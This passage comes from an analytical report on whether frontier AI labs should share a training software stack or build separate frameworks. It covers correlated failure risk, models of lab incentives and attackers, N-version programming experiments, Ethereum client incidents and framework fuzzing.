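| Chance that all labs fail | *p* | 2% | *q*ⁿ | 3 in a billion | 3 in 10 million |

With five labs, as with two, using equally reliable separate stacks changes whether labs fail together but not the average number of failures. With a shared stack, all five labs fail about one year in fifty. With separate stacks, at least one lab fails about one year in ten, and usually only one. If each separate stack is less reliable because it has fewer testers, and *q* is 5 percent, the average rises from 0.10 to 0.25 lab failures a year.

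How reliable separate stacks need to be depends on the goal. If *p* is 2 percent, separate stacks reduce the average number of failures when *q* is below 2 percent. They make a failure at one or more labs less likely only if *q* is below about 0.4 percent, but they make a failure at all five labs less likely as long as *q* is below about 46 percent.

The model overstates both the danger of a shared stack and the protection that separate stacks provide. A shared flaw might miss a lab that has rewritten the faulty code, and separate stacks are not fully independent. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found that assuming independence overstates how much extra effort an attacker needs against diverse software, so the estimate of 3 in a billion is far too low. Serious harm may also occur when fewer than five labs fail. The chance that at least three labs fail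 is 2 percent with the shared stack and about 1 in 860 with separate stacks that each have a 5 percent risk.

### Theft, sabotage, stoppages and stolen credentials

For theft of model weights, the first success may do most of the damage, because a thief who already has one frontier model gains less from a second. Suppose the first theft does 100 units of harm and each further theft adds 10, so that theft from all five labs does 140. If a shared stack has a 2 percent chance each year of exposing them all, the average harm is 2.8 units a year. With five separate stacks that are each as reliable as the shared one, the average is about 9.6 units, because at least one theft is almost five times as likely.

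This result assumes that a thief would accept any frontier model. If the thief wants only the most capable one, the risk of theft is the risk that the leading lab is breached, and the other labs' choice of stack makes little difference.

Labs may also fail to notice a theft. SecurityWeek pointed out that an intruder can copy weights without altering the original file. A lab that doesn't know about the theft can't warn the others, so an intruder could exploit the same flaw at one lab after another.

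Research know-how is different, because each lab probably has some methods that the others lack. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, estimates that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A thief might therefore gain much from a second or third lab. But know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Experts in the study thought that even weak attackers could exploit human and organisational weaknesses, which a different framework would not fix.

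Sabotage and silent numerical errors are more dangerous when they affect every lab. If one model has a hidden fault, its users can switch to another, and its developers may notice that it does worse than its rivals. A faulty kernel that held back all five models equally would leave no such gap to investigate. Even with separate stacks, though, sabotage of one widely used model could still do great damage.

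When training stops at one lab, it mostly hurts that lab, because its rivals carry on and people can still use the models it has already released. If training stops at all five, progress that depends on new models slows everywhere. Suppose each stoppage does 1 unit of harm, and a stoppage at all five adds another *X* units. The shared stack then causes an average of 0.10 + 0.02*X* units of harm a year, while separate stacks with a 5 percent risk cause about 0.25. Separate stacks therefore do better if *X* is more than 7.5, which is one and a half times the harm of five single stoppages. A halt of a few days might not cause that much extra harm, but one lasting months probably would.

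The harm from stolen credentials grows roughly with the number of victims, so the average harm is the best guide. The breach at Mercor led to a class action affecting more than 40,000 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). Nolan compared it with a 2023 attack on MOVEit, a file-transfer tool, in which the criminal group Cl0p used one flaw to breach hundreds of organisations, affecting nearly 100 million people. Cl0p's extortion attempts continued for months. Criminals who steal from thousands of victims at once may need time to exploit them all, which some victims can use to replace their credentials. Others will have only hours, as the second LiteLLM attack showed.

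Credentials can also turn one breach into several. Banks face a similar problem. Beale and colleagues argued in 2011 that banks with different investments are less likely to fail together, but Kobayashi (2012), in *Diversity among banks may increase systemic risk*, found that this advantage disappears when one bank's failure can bring down others. In the five-lab example with *q* at 2 percent, suppose any breach has a chance *s* of spreading to all the other labs. The chance that all five fail is then about 0.096*s*, which exceeds the shared stack's 2 percent once *s* is above about 21 percent. Labs do not normally give each other access to their clusters, so *s* is probably much lower for weights. It could be higher for data held by a common supplier such as Mercor.

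| Harm | How damage grows with the number of labs | Better arrangement if all stacks are equally reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of any frontier model's weights | Mostly with the first lab | Shared |
| Theft of research know-how | With each lab | Little difference |
| Sabotage or silent error | Sharply once few sound models remain | Separate |
| Stoppage of training | Sharply if every lab stops for long | Separate |
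| Theft of credentials | Roughly in proportion | Little difference, unless breaches spread |

### Why simultaneous failures take longer to repair

The same number of failures can do more damage when they happen together. *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management* (Chen, Kataria and Krishnan, 2011) models a firm that can run one software configuration on all its computers or divide them between two. In the model, failed computers wait in a queue for repair, so when many fail at once, some stay out of use for a long time.

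In the model, attacks that work on the first configuration arrive at a rate *a*, and attacks that work on the second arrive at a rate *ma*. Some attacks work on both, at a rate *ca*. Suppose the firm has *N* computers and runs the first configuration on a share *x* of them, and an attacked computer fails with probability *f*. The formula that Chen and colleagues give for the average number of failures per attack then implies a number of failures per unit of time equal to

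*aNf* [*x* + *m*(1 − *x*)]

If attackers target both configurations equally often, *m* is 1 and *x* disappears from the formula. Dividing the computers then doesn't change the average number of failures, but it does change how many happen at once, and therefore the repair time.

Suppose a firm has ten computers and one technician, who repairs one computer a day. If an attack disables all ten, the first is out of use for one day and the last for ten, so the firm loses 55 computer-days in total. If the firm divides the computers equally between two configurations and a separate attack disables each half, it loses 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 computer-days in each attack. Ten computers still fail, but the firm loses 30 computer-days instead of 55, provided the technician repairs the first five before the second attack.

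This makes software different from an investment portfolio. Spreading money over many shares makes returns steadier without raising the average, so it appeals only to people who dislike risk. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, an earlier version of the 2011 paper, pointed out that diverse software can reduce the average loss, which would give even a firm that cares only about its average costs a reason to diversify.

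Dividing the machines helps only if attackers target the configurations at similar rates and the configurations share few flaws. If attackers target one configuration much less than the other, the firm may do better to put everything on that one. In the ten-computer example, dividing the machines no longer reduces the loss once attacks on the second configuration are about 2.7 times as frequent as attacks on the first. If half of the attacks on each configuration also work on the other, the loss rises from 30 to 42.5 computer-days. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* examines how to distribute software when different products share flaws, as PyTorch and JAX do when both rely on NVIDIA's libraries.

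The benefits of diversification also have to justify its cost. Chen and colleagues accounted for the benefits of compatible software, and considered spending the money on preventing attacks or adding repair capacity instead. With ten technicians, each failed computer in the example would be working again after a day, and dividing the computers between different software would save no repair time.

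The queue model describes some lab failures poorly. Each lab has its own engineers, and once the PyTorch maintainers have written a fix, five labs can install it at the same time. One common bug may even be quicker to fix than five different ones. The model applies better when the labs need the same outside specialists, for instance if a bad firmware update forces a cloud provider to restore thousands of machines one by one. It also applies inside a lab, where a small team may have to check many damaged training runs.

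### A lab's interest and society's

Chen and colleagues' firm owns all the computers, so it bears all the losses from a simultaneous failure, whereas no single lab would. Suppose all five labs share a stack with a 2 percent risk of failure, and one considers moving to a private stack with a 5 percent risk. The move would cut the chance that all five fail from 2 percent to 0.1 percent (2 percent of 5 percent). But it would raise that lab's own risk from 2 to 5 percent, and the lab would also pay for the new stack. Everyone would benefit from the lower joint risk, so each lab would prefer another one to move.

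Competition can strengthen this preference. A lab that stops training while its rivals continue falls behind, but a stoppage at every lab leaves their ranking mostly unchanged. A lab that cares mainly about its position may therefore prefer to share its rivals' risks.

Some incentives encourage labs to use different software. *Software Diversity* (2012) treats the choice of software as a game in which owners do better by choosing differently. If attackers concentrate on the most common software, a lab can protect itself by using something else, which also makes a joint failure less likely. This protection works better against criminals than against a government that wants one particular lab's weights.

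Labs can also be exposed to each other's carelessness. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) studied firms whose safety depends partly on what other firms do. In their main example, an airline that checks its own passengers' bags can still receive a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that does not. For many combinations of cost and risk, they found two stable outcomes: every firm invests in protection, or none does.

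Two labs that exchange files could face a similar choice. Suppose a breach would cost either lab $100 million, an unprotected lab has a 20 percent chance of a direct breach, and an unprotected partner adds an independent 10 percent chance of a breach through the shared files. If its partner is protected, protecting itself cuts a lab's risk from 20 percent to zero, which is worth $20 million. If its partner is unprotected, the risk falls from 28 to 10 percent, which is worth only $18 million. A safeguard that costs $19 million is therefore worth buying only if the other lab buys it too. Both labs could stay unprotected even though each would be better off if both bought the safeguard.

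Whose security efforts matter depends on the type of harm. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* distinguishes "total effort" games, in which protection depends on what everyone contributes, from "weakest link" games, in which it depends on the least protected participant. Testing a shared framework is close to total effort, since any lab can find and report a flaw. Preventing the theft of any frontier model is closer to weakest link, because strong security at four labs cannot make up for weak security at a fifth.

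Insurance could make labs pay for part of the shared risk. Suppose one insurer covers all five labs for $100 million each. If every stack has a 2 percent annual risk, the insurer pays out an average of $10 million a year whether or not the labs share a stack. With a shared stack, it must be able to pay $500 million in one year. With separate stacks, the chance of paying more than $100 million is only about 0.4 percent. The insurer could reasonably charge more for the shared stack because it must hold more in reserve.

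This would still leave out harm to uninsured people, such as users of a sabotaged model. Kunreuther and Heal also found that insurance and legal liability do not necessarily lead firms to invest the right amount in security. They suggested regulation, taxes or coordination through an industry association. *Managing Interdependent Information Security Risks* (Zhao, Xue and Whinston, 2013) likewise found that insurance does not correct inefficient spending when firms' risks depend on one another. It examined risk pooling, in which firms cover part of each other's losses, as an alternative. A pool of labs would work badly if they all used the same stack, since they might all need money at once.

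### How an attacker might use a shared flaw

An attacker who finds a flaw in a shared stack may be able to use it against five labs with little work beyond finding it once. Each use could also reveal the flaw, and the resulting fix would protect all five. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this trade-off for a single target. It defines Stealth, *S*, as the chance that an attack method still works a year later if the attacker uses it now, and Persistence, *P*, as the chance that it still works a year later if the attacker does not use it.

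The attacker uses the method only when the stakes reach a chosen threshold. If *u* is the chance of that happening in a given year, *G* is the average gain from a use, and *w* is the value today of one unit of gain next year, the value of the method is

*V* = *u*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *u*)*wPV*

The first part covers years when the attacker uses the method, and the second covers years of waiting. In one example, the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6, *w* is 0.9, and using the method halves its chance of survival. If Persistence is 10 percent, the attacker should use the method immediately, however low the stakes. If it is 80 percent, the attacker should wait for stakes of at least 3, and if it is 100 percent, for at least 4. High Stealth favors earlier use, because an attacker who can use a method repeatedly has less reason to save it.

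Poor Stealth gives an attacker a reason to strike all the labs at once. Suppose there are five labs, each attack succeeds and stays unnoticed with probability *S*, and all the labs install a fix as soon as one notices. An attacker who targets one lab at a time then reaches 1 + *S* + *S*² + *S*³ + *S*⁴ of them on average, which is about 1.9 labs if *S* is 50 percent and 4.1 if it is 90 percent. If the attacker hits all five at once, the warning comes too late. This helps someone who wants to stop training everywhere, but makes little difference to a thief who needs only one lab's weights.

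The two kinds of attack also differ in how easy they are to hide. Axelrod and Iliev describe Stuxnet, a program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and escaped detection for 17 months. It made some of them speed up in short, damaging bursts while the control panel showed nothing wrong. By contrast, when an attack spread to 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco, the company noticed promptly and finished cleaning up within four days. Subtle sabotage of model training could stay hidden as Stuxnet did, but labs would notice a stoppage at once. An attacker who found a flaw that can stop training would therefore have more reason to save it for an important moment.

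Public scrutiny makes it riskier for attackers to save a flaw for later. Axelrod and Iliev argued that when more people search for flaws, Persistence falls and attackers use the flaws they know about sooner. The figures available to them suggested that rediscovery was rare, with only about 3 to 5 percent of the hundreds of vulnerabilities found in Chrome and Firefox independently rediscovered over three years. Those figures predate cheap searches by AI models, which should have lowered Persistence considerably, especially for code that anyone can download.

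More recent evidence suggests that using an unknown flaw can expose it fairly quickly. *Racing the Patch* examined 60 campaigns by sophisticated attackers, mostly working for governments, between January 2024 and July 2025. Victims took 42 days to detect attacks that used unknown flaws, compared with 156 days for attacks that relied on tools already on the victim's systems. But only 8.3 percent of the campaigns used an unknown flaw, so the 42-day figure is based on about five cases, and the study could not include undetected campaigns. In 40 percent of the campaigns, the attackers got in by deceiving people, which would work equally well against a lab with its own framework.

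Criminals who steal credentials can profit at any time, so they have little reason to wait. Governments may save a flaw for a crisis. Axelrod and Iliev warned defenders not to judge their exposure by the attacks they see in quiet periods.

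## Whether separately written frameworks fail separately

The chance of five separate stacks all failing in the same year, each with a 5 percent risk, is about 3 in 10 million if they fail independently, meaning that a failure at one lab makes a failure at another no more likely. If failures tend to occur together, the true figure is higher. Computer scientists interested in aircraft and other safety-critical systems tested the same assumption of independence in the 1980s, and it did not hold.

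### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write the same program from one specification. A computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer. The hope is that different programmers will rarely make mistakes in the same place. The Airbus A310 used a simpler form, in which two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected.

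The best-known test of this idea is Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two universities, in Virginia and California, to each write a program that examines simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students knew they must not discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and each got a different set so that a common test would not remove the same mistakes from all of them.

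They then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a reference version, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million such inputs correspond to about 20 years of real use.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 percent confidence level, with a test statistic of 100.51 against a threshold of 2.33.

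One pair of programs shows how strong the effect could be. A version written in Virginia failed 2,297 times, and one written in California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they should have failed together about twice (2,297 × 936 ÷ 1,000,000), but they did so 325 times.

About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved more than one version. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding made borderline cases come out wrong. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' grasp of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification. Developers of training frameworks, who do a lot of low-precision arithmetic, could easily share a mistake like the cosine one.

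### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They said that the problem was too small, the testing inadequate and the development process too casual. They also pointed out that in a UCLA experiment with six versions, only one pair of identical faults turned up among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

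In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson argued that counting identical faults does not test independence. Two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code. UCLA had not published the failure rates that a proper test requires. Its specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics had written 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's and also found that they did not fail independently.

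That replication makes it hard to defend independence. But people have often cited the 1986 result as a reason not to use diverse software at all, and the data do not support that. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that groups of three versions, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. The published counts of joint failures make it possible to work out averages for every possible pair and trio:

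| Group of versions | Observed failures per million inputs | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| One version | 702 | 702 |
| Two versions, both wrong | 13 | 0.4 |
| Three versions, at least two wrong | 37 | 1.1 |

Two separately written versions failed together about 36 times as often as independence would predict. Yet when one version failed, a second got the right answer about 98 percent of the time. The 98 percent figure matters more to a lab that wants to check its calculations on a second framework, while the factor of 36 matters more to anyone estimating the chance of a disaster at every lab.

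These figures are averages, and some trios in the experiment were less reliable than some single versions. The benefit also differed greatly between experiments. In the NASA study, majority voting among three versions cut the average failure rate from 0.6 percent to 0.02 percent. In an earlier UCLA study, the rate fell only from 27 to 20 percent, though the inputs there may have been unusually difficult.

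### Why programmers who never meet make the same mistakes

A year before Knight and Leveson's paper appeared in a journal, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explained mathematically that separate development does not produce independent failures, because some inputs are harder than others for everybody.

Imagine all the versions of a program that developers might write, and let θ(*x*) be the chance that a version picked at random from them fails on input *x*. The average of θ over the inputs that arise in use, E[θ], is the chance that a random version fails on a random input. Now take two versions whose authors had no contact. On a particular input *x*, both fail with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*). Averaging over all inputs gives

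P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

If two versions failed independently, the probability that both fail would be (E[θ])² alone. Var(θ), the variance in difficulty across inputs, is zero only if every input is equally hard. In practice, then, two versions will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, however carefully managers keep the teams apart.

Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, that a random version fails on a hard input with probability θ = 0.5, and that no version fails on the rest. A random version then fails on 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 of inputs. If failures were independent, the chance that two versions both fail would be 0.005² = 0.000025. The true figure is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which is 100 times as high. If one version fails, the input must be hard, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 0.5 percent to 50 percent.

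The error from assuming independence grows with the number of versions. In this example, the chance that five versions all fail is 0.01 × 0.5⁵, or about 3 in 10,000, whereas it would be about 3 in a trillion if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee found a similar pattern for majority voting. In one of their invented cases, using five versions reduced failures about a hundredfold, but the reduction calculated by assuming independence was more than 100,000-fold.

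An input to a training framework might be a tensor of a certain shape, size and number format. Most are routine, but some are probably awkward for anyone who writes a kernel, such as a tensor with no elements, one with too many elements for a 32-bit counter, or one whose values are close to the largest that a low-precision format can hold. Two labs that train similar models on similar chips are also likely to run into the same awkward cases at about the same time.

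It is hard to show by testing that separately written frameworks fail independently. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail. According to Littlewood and colleagues, engineers must see a system work about 4,600 times in a row to be 99 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses. Showing with the same confidence that the chance of a joint failure at all labs is below 1 percent a year would take about 460 years without one, so a few years without a joint failure are very weak evidence that the risk is that low.

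### Choosing different methods on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team works in the same general way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, asked what happens if managers make the teams use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own pattern of difficulty, θ₁(*x*) and θ₂(*x*), and

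P(both fail) = E[θ₁] × E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance, Cov(θ₁, θ₂), is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two versions could in theory fail together less often than independence predicts.

In the example above, suppose each method still has trouble with 1 percent of inputs, but only half of those inputs are the same for both. The chance that both versions fail drops from 0.0025 to 0.00125, which is still 50 times what it would be if they failed independently. It would fall to the independent figure only if the two methods shared just one in a hundred of their hard inputs. Deliberate differences are therefore worth having even when the versions' failures remain far from independent.

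Real methods probably overlap a good deal. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data, and a negative one only in a rather artificial experiment in which researchers had planted errors in programs. Different methods also help less if one is worse, since a version full of bugs will fail on the inputs that are hard for both methods as well as on those that are hard only for its own. Isolating teams can also make mistakes in the requirements harder to catch. According to Littlewood and colleagues, Boeing decided not to write separate versions of the flight software for its 777 because doing so would have restricted the discussion between software and system engineers that helps to catch such mistakes.

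PyTorch and JAX are closer to Littlewood and Miller's case than to Eckhardt and Lee's, because JAX was designed around a compiler and PyTorch added one later. A lab whose own framework closely follows PyTorch's design gets less of this benefit, even if its engineers write all the code themselves.

### Random numbers and shared lower layers

Two frameworks that share a lower layer can fail together from a common cause, meaning a single fault or event in that layer. The labs' shared use of cuBLAS and NCCL is the obvious example, but frameworks can also overlap in less visible places.

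One is random-number generation. Frameworks use random numbers to set a model's initial weights, shuffle its training data and temporarily switch off parts of the network during training. A biased or predictable generator could make a model slightly worse, or unfair to some groups, without causing an error message. The generators are really fixed formulas that turn a starting number, the seed, into a sequence that looks random. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, compared how the main frameworks do this:

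| Framework | Default generator | Default seed | Code it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | Mersenne Twister on CPUs, Philox on GPUs | Usually from the operating system | Its own |
| JAX | ThreeFry | None; the user must supply one | XLA and TSL |
| TensorFlow | Philox | From the operating system, through TSL | TSL, plus XLA for some options |

An error in PyTorch's own random-number generator would not affect JAX. A mistake in how PyTorch obtains seeds could not either, because JAX leaves that to the user. But an error in TSL, a library of basic functions that Google's frameworks share, could affect both JAX and TensorFlow. PyTorch and TensorFlow implement the Philox algorithm separately, so a coding error in one would not affect the other, but a mathematical weakness in Philox would affect both.

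All three frameworks' tests also have a similar gap. Prabhu and colleagues found that developers mostly check whether the same seed reproduces the same numbers, and seldom whether the numbers follow the right statistical pattern. As far as they knew, none of the frameworks' developers put their generators through a standard set of statistical tests. This fits one of Knight and Leveson's suggestions, that the mistakes programs share may be the ones ordinary testing misses. Errors of a kind that no team tests for can survive in all three frameworks.

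### Copied code

Separate projects can also share a flaw because one copied it from another. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ*, covered in The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (November 2025), describes several such flaws in inference servers, the programs that run trained models and answer users' requests. The servers accepted messages over a network without checking who had sent them, and opened them with pickle, the Python format that can run code. An attacker who could reach such a server might take control of it.

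Oligo's researchers first noticed the problem in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024. They then found nearly identical code in NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang, Modular's Max Server, and Sarathi-Serve, a Microsoft research project. Projects had copied some files from one another almost line for line. The faulty file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Modular had borrowed from both projects.

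These six servers were nominally separate products from competing organisations, but for this flaw they were close to a single server.

Copying the code also slowed the repair. Meta fixed its server in October 2024, but the fixes for vLLM and TensorRT-LLM came in May 2025 and Modular's in June. When Oligo published its report, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable. Because the code was copied, each project had to find and fix the flaw separately. If all six had used one library for this job, a single fix could have reached them all as soon as they updated.

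Inference servers are not training frameworks, but engineers building an in-house framework may also be tempted to copy a difficult component from PyTorch. If they don't record where each file came from, nobody will know which upstream fixes the lab still needs.

### Code written by the same AI model

AI coding agents could give separately written frameworks a common cause of failure even when nobody copies code between them. These agents have also revived interest in N-version programming by making separate versions easier to write. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have begun experimenting with having language models write many versions of a program from one specification.

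In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the difficulty θ(*x*) of an input *x* depends on who or what writes the programs. Human programmers vary in their habits and training, so on a hard input some will go wrong and others won't. Programs from a single AI model may be much more alike, so frameworks it writes separately might still fail on the same inputs.

In the earlier example, 1 percent of inputs are hard, and half of all human-written versions fail on each of them. If an AI model always got the same half of those hard inputs right and the other half wrong, each of its programs would fail on 0.5 percent of inputs, the same rate as the human ones, but they would all fail on the same inputs. The chance that two versions both fail would double, from 0.25 to 0.5 percent. The chance that five versions all fail would also be 0.5 percent, 16 times the figure for human programmers.

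Real AI models vary more than this from one attempt to the next, and it is unclear how often they make the same mistakes in framework code. Oligo's researchers remarked that tools such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples, safe or not, but did not measure how often. Using models from different companies would probably help, but less if those models learned from the same public code.

Labs could test whether separately written versions fail separately, with fairly little effort, by repeating Knight and Leveson's experiment on a few kernels. A single AI model would write one set of versions, several models would write another, and people would write a third. Labs could then compare how often pairs in each set fail together to see how much diversity each approach provides.

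### Ethereum's separately written clients

Ethereum, a public blockchain, has deliberately diversified its software on a large scale. Thousands of computers jointly keep its record of transactions. Participants called validators vote on each new block of entries, and a block becomes final once two-thirds of the votes support it. Several teams write separate programs, called clients, for taking part, so that a bug in one does not bring down the whole network.

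On 4 December 2025, nearly all the computers running the Prysm client became overloaded. They had received votes based on an out-of-date view of the chain, and they rebuilt an old state of the entire network to check each one. According to Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems*, the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks over about four and a half hours, and voting participation fell as low as 75 percent. Participation stayed above two-thirds, so blocks still became final and ordinary users noticed little. Prysm's developers announced a workaround within two hours.

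Offchain Labs, which develops Prysm, credited the other clients for this. A faulty client with more than a third of the network would have stopped blocks from becoming final, and one with more than two-thirds could have made an invalid chain final. The protection therefore depended on each client's market share as well as the number of clients. Afterwards, the share of Lighthouse, a rival client, may have risen above 56 percent. Users who all leave a faulty client for the same alternative can create a new monoculture.

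An earlier incident, in May 2023, went less well because similar out-of-date votes overloaded both Prysm and another client, Teku. Prysm had only about a third of the network, but participation fell to about 31 percent at its lowest, and on two consecutive days blocks temporarily stopped becoming final. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, these votes were a hard input for both teams. Lighthouse coped because its developers had chosen to let it discard such votes. That choice could have caused trouble if the network had been split, so it was a difference in method and not just better code.

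The clearest shared mistake came on 24 February 2025, when developers tested an upgrade on Holesky, one of Ethereum's test networks. Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident* reports that three clients (Geth, Nethermind and Besu) accepted an invalid block because they had the wrong address for the contract that handles validators' deposits. The address differs between networks, and Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* reports that three of the five teams had not set it for Holesky. The other two clients, Erigon and Reth, rejected the block, and the network split, with most of it on the invalid side.

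The three teams had not all made the same mistake. EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* explains that some clients had an all-zero address and others had the main network's address. These different faults led to the same failure, as Knight and Leveson had said they could. The specification for this part of the upgrade was a likely common cause. ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* notes that it gave only the main network's address.

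Nine days later, when the upgrade reached a second test network, Sepolia, a problem with that network's own deposit contract stopped many clients from including transactions in blocks. Beiko (2025) wrote in *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update* that developers had identified the cause within minutes and that a fix restored normal service that afternoon.

Training frameworks have no single specification like Ethereum's, so PyTorch's and JAX's developers are less likely to inherit the same omission. But they read the same research papers and chip makers' manuals. If a published formula for an optimiser contains an error, every team that implements it faithfully will reproduce the error.

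Ethereum's clients must agree on every block, so a disagreement soon becomes obvious. On Holesky, the two clients that rejected the bad block helped to show that something was wrong. Two labs that train different models in different frameworks lack this check because they never compare their calculations, so an error in one framework can go unnoticed.

### How a small common cause changes the odds

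The five-lab estimate can take common causes into account. Suppose each stack has a risk *q* of failing in a given year, and a share β of that risk comes from causes that hit all *n* stacks at once. The rest is independent. Then

P(all fail) = β*q* + (1 − β*q*) × [(1 − β)*q*]ⁿ

P(any fails) = 1 − (1 − β*q*) × [1 − (1 − β)*q*]ⁿ

With five stacks, *q* = 0.05 and β = 0.1, a common cause makes all five fail with probability 0.005 a year. Each stack also has an independent failure risk of 0.045 a year. The chance that all five fail in a year is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.045⁵, or about 0.5 percent. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.995 × 0.955⁵, or about 21 percent.

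| Share of risk from common causes | Chance that all five fail | Chance that any fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 in 10 million | 22.6% |
| 1% | 0.05% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 21.0% |
| 40% | 2% | 15.8% |
| All | 5% | 5% |

If common causes account for even 1 percent of each stack's failure risk, a joint failure is more than a thousand times as likely as it would be if the stacks failed independently, while the chance that at least one fails barely changes. Almost all of the risk of a joint failure comes from those common causes. With a 10 percent share, perfecting the separate parts of every stack would still leave about a 0.5 percent chance that all five fail, while halving the flaws in the layers they share would halve that chance. Labs worried mainly about failing together might therefore gain more from checking NCCL and its drivers than from writing a sixth framework.

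The formula oversimplifies by assuming that a common cause affects every system. On Holesky the mistake affected three of five clients, and a flaw in NVIDIA's libraries would not affect a lab that trained only on TPUs. The formula is still useful for comparing separate stacks with a shared one. If the shared stack has a 2 percent risk of failure and the separate stacks 5 percent each, separation makes a joint failure less likely only when common causes account for less than 40 percent of the separate stacks' risk.

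Nobody has measured that share for the labs' software, but OpenSSL's history gives a rough idea for forks. Seven of the 19 flaws in BoringSSL's 2026 reviews, or 37 percent, predated the fork, so a copy that had deleted nothing would still have shared them about 12 years later. A recent fork of PyTorch would share more. If poor upkeep also raised each lab's risk from 2 to 5 percent, the labs would be at least as likely to fail together as if they had all stayed on PyTorch.

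## Whether scrutiny finds and fixes framework flaws in time

A fix in PyTorch protects a lab only after it reaches the lab's own copy. Someone must first find and report the flaw, and the maintainers must confirm it, repair it and release a new version. The lab's engineers must then upgrade or merge the change, test the result and restart their jobs. Until they finish, an attacker who knows about the flaw can still use it.

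Outsiders can time only some of these steps:

| Interval | Public evidence |
|---|---|
| From the faulty code's first appearance to discovery | Version history dates the code, but usually only the finder knows the date of discovery |
| From discovery to report | None, unless the finder publishes a timeline |
| From report to fix | Public issues and proposed changes; private reports stay hidden until an advisory appears |
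| From fix to release | Dates of the code change and the release |
| From release to installation in a lab | None |

Labs don't announce when they install fixes, so Debian is a rough stand-in, because it also keeps its own copies of PyTorch and carries fixes into them. On 4 December 2026, Debian's security tracker listed 39 PyTorch flaws that were still open in at least one Debian release. Debian had fixed 20 of them in its development version, but only four of those fixes had reached its current stable release, and none had reached the release before that. The list probably leaves out flaws that Debian has fixed in every release, which would make the delays look worse than they are. PyTorch also matters far more to a lab than to Debian. Even so, a finished fix can clearly fail to reach the copies people run.

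### How a fuzzer tests a framework

Fuzzing means testing a program with large numbers of generated inputs to provoke failures. Purely random inputs work badly on a framework, because most of them break its rules and it rejects them before any interesting code runs. A convolution, for example, slides a small filter across an input such as an image. If the input is *H* values wide and the filter has *K* elements, with padding *P* on each side, a spacing of *D* between the filter's elements and steps of size *S*, the width of the output is

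(*H* + 2*P* − *D*(*K* − 1) − 1)/*S* + 1

If the input is 128 wide, the filter is 5 wide and the other three values are 1, the output is 126 wide. A valid test has to satisfy this formula and several other conditions, such as the input being wider than the filter.

In *GPU-Fuzz*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 45 such rules for 13 operators from the frameworks' documentation, which took two of the researchers about a month. Their fuzzer passes the rules to a solver, a program that finds numbers satisfying all of them. On its own, the solver tends to return the same few solutions, so after each test GPU-Fuzz picks one setting at random and forbids the value just used, which pushes the solver towards untried combinations.

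A fuzzer also needs an oracle, which is a way to recognise a failure. The simplest oracle is a crash. GPU-Fuzz adds an NVIDIA tool that reports when a GPU program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. Other fuzzers rely on differential testing. In *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Heuristic Guidance Based on Multiple Model Measurements*, Zou, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the same generated models in TensorFlow, PyTorch and Huawei's MindSpore and looked for the largest difference between the outputs. They found 19 new crashes and 175 cases of inconsistent or undefined results.

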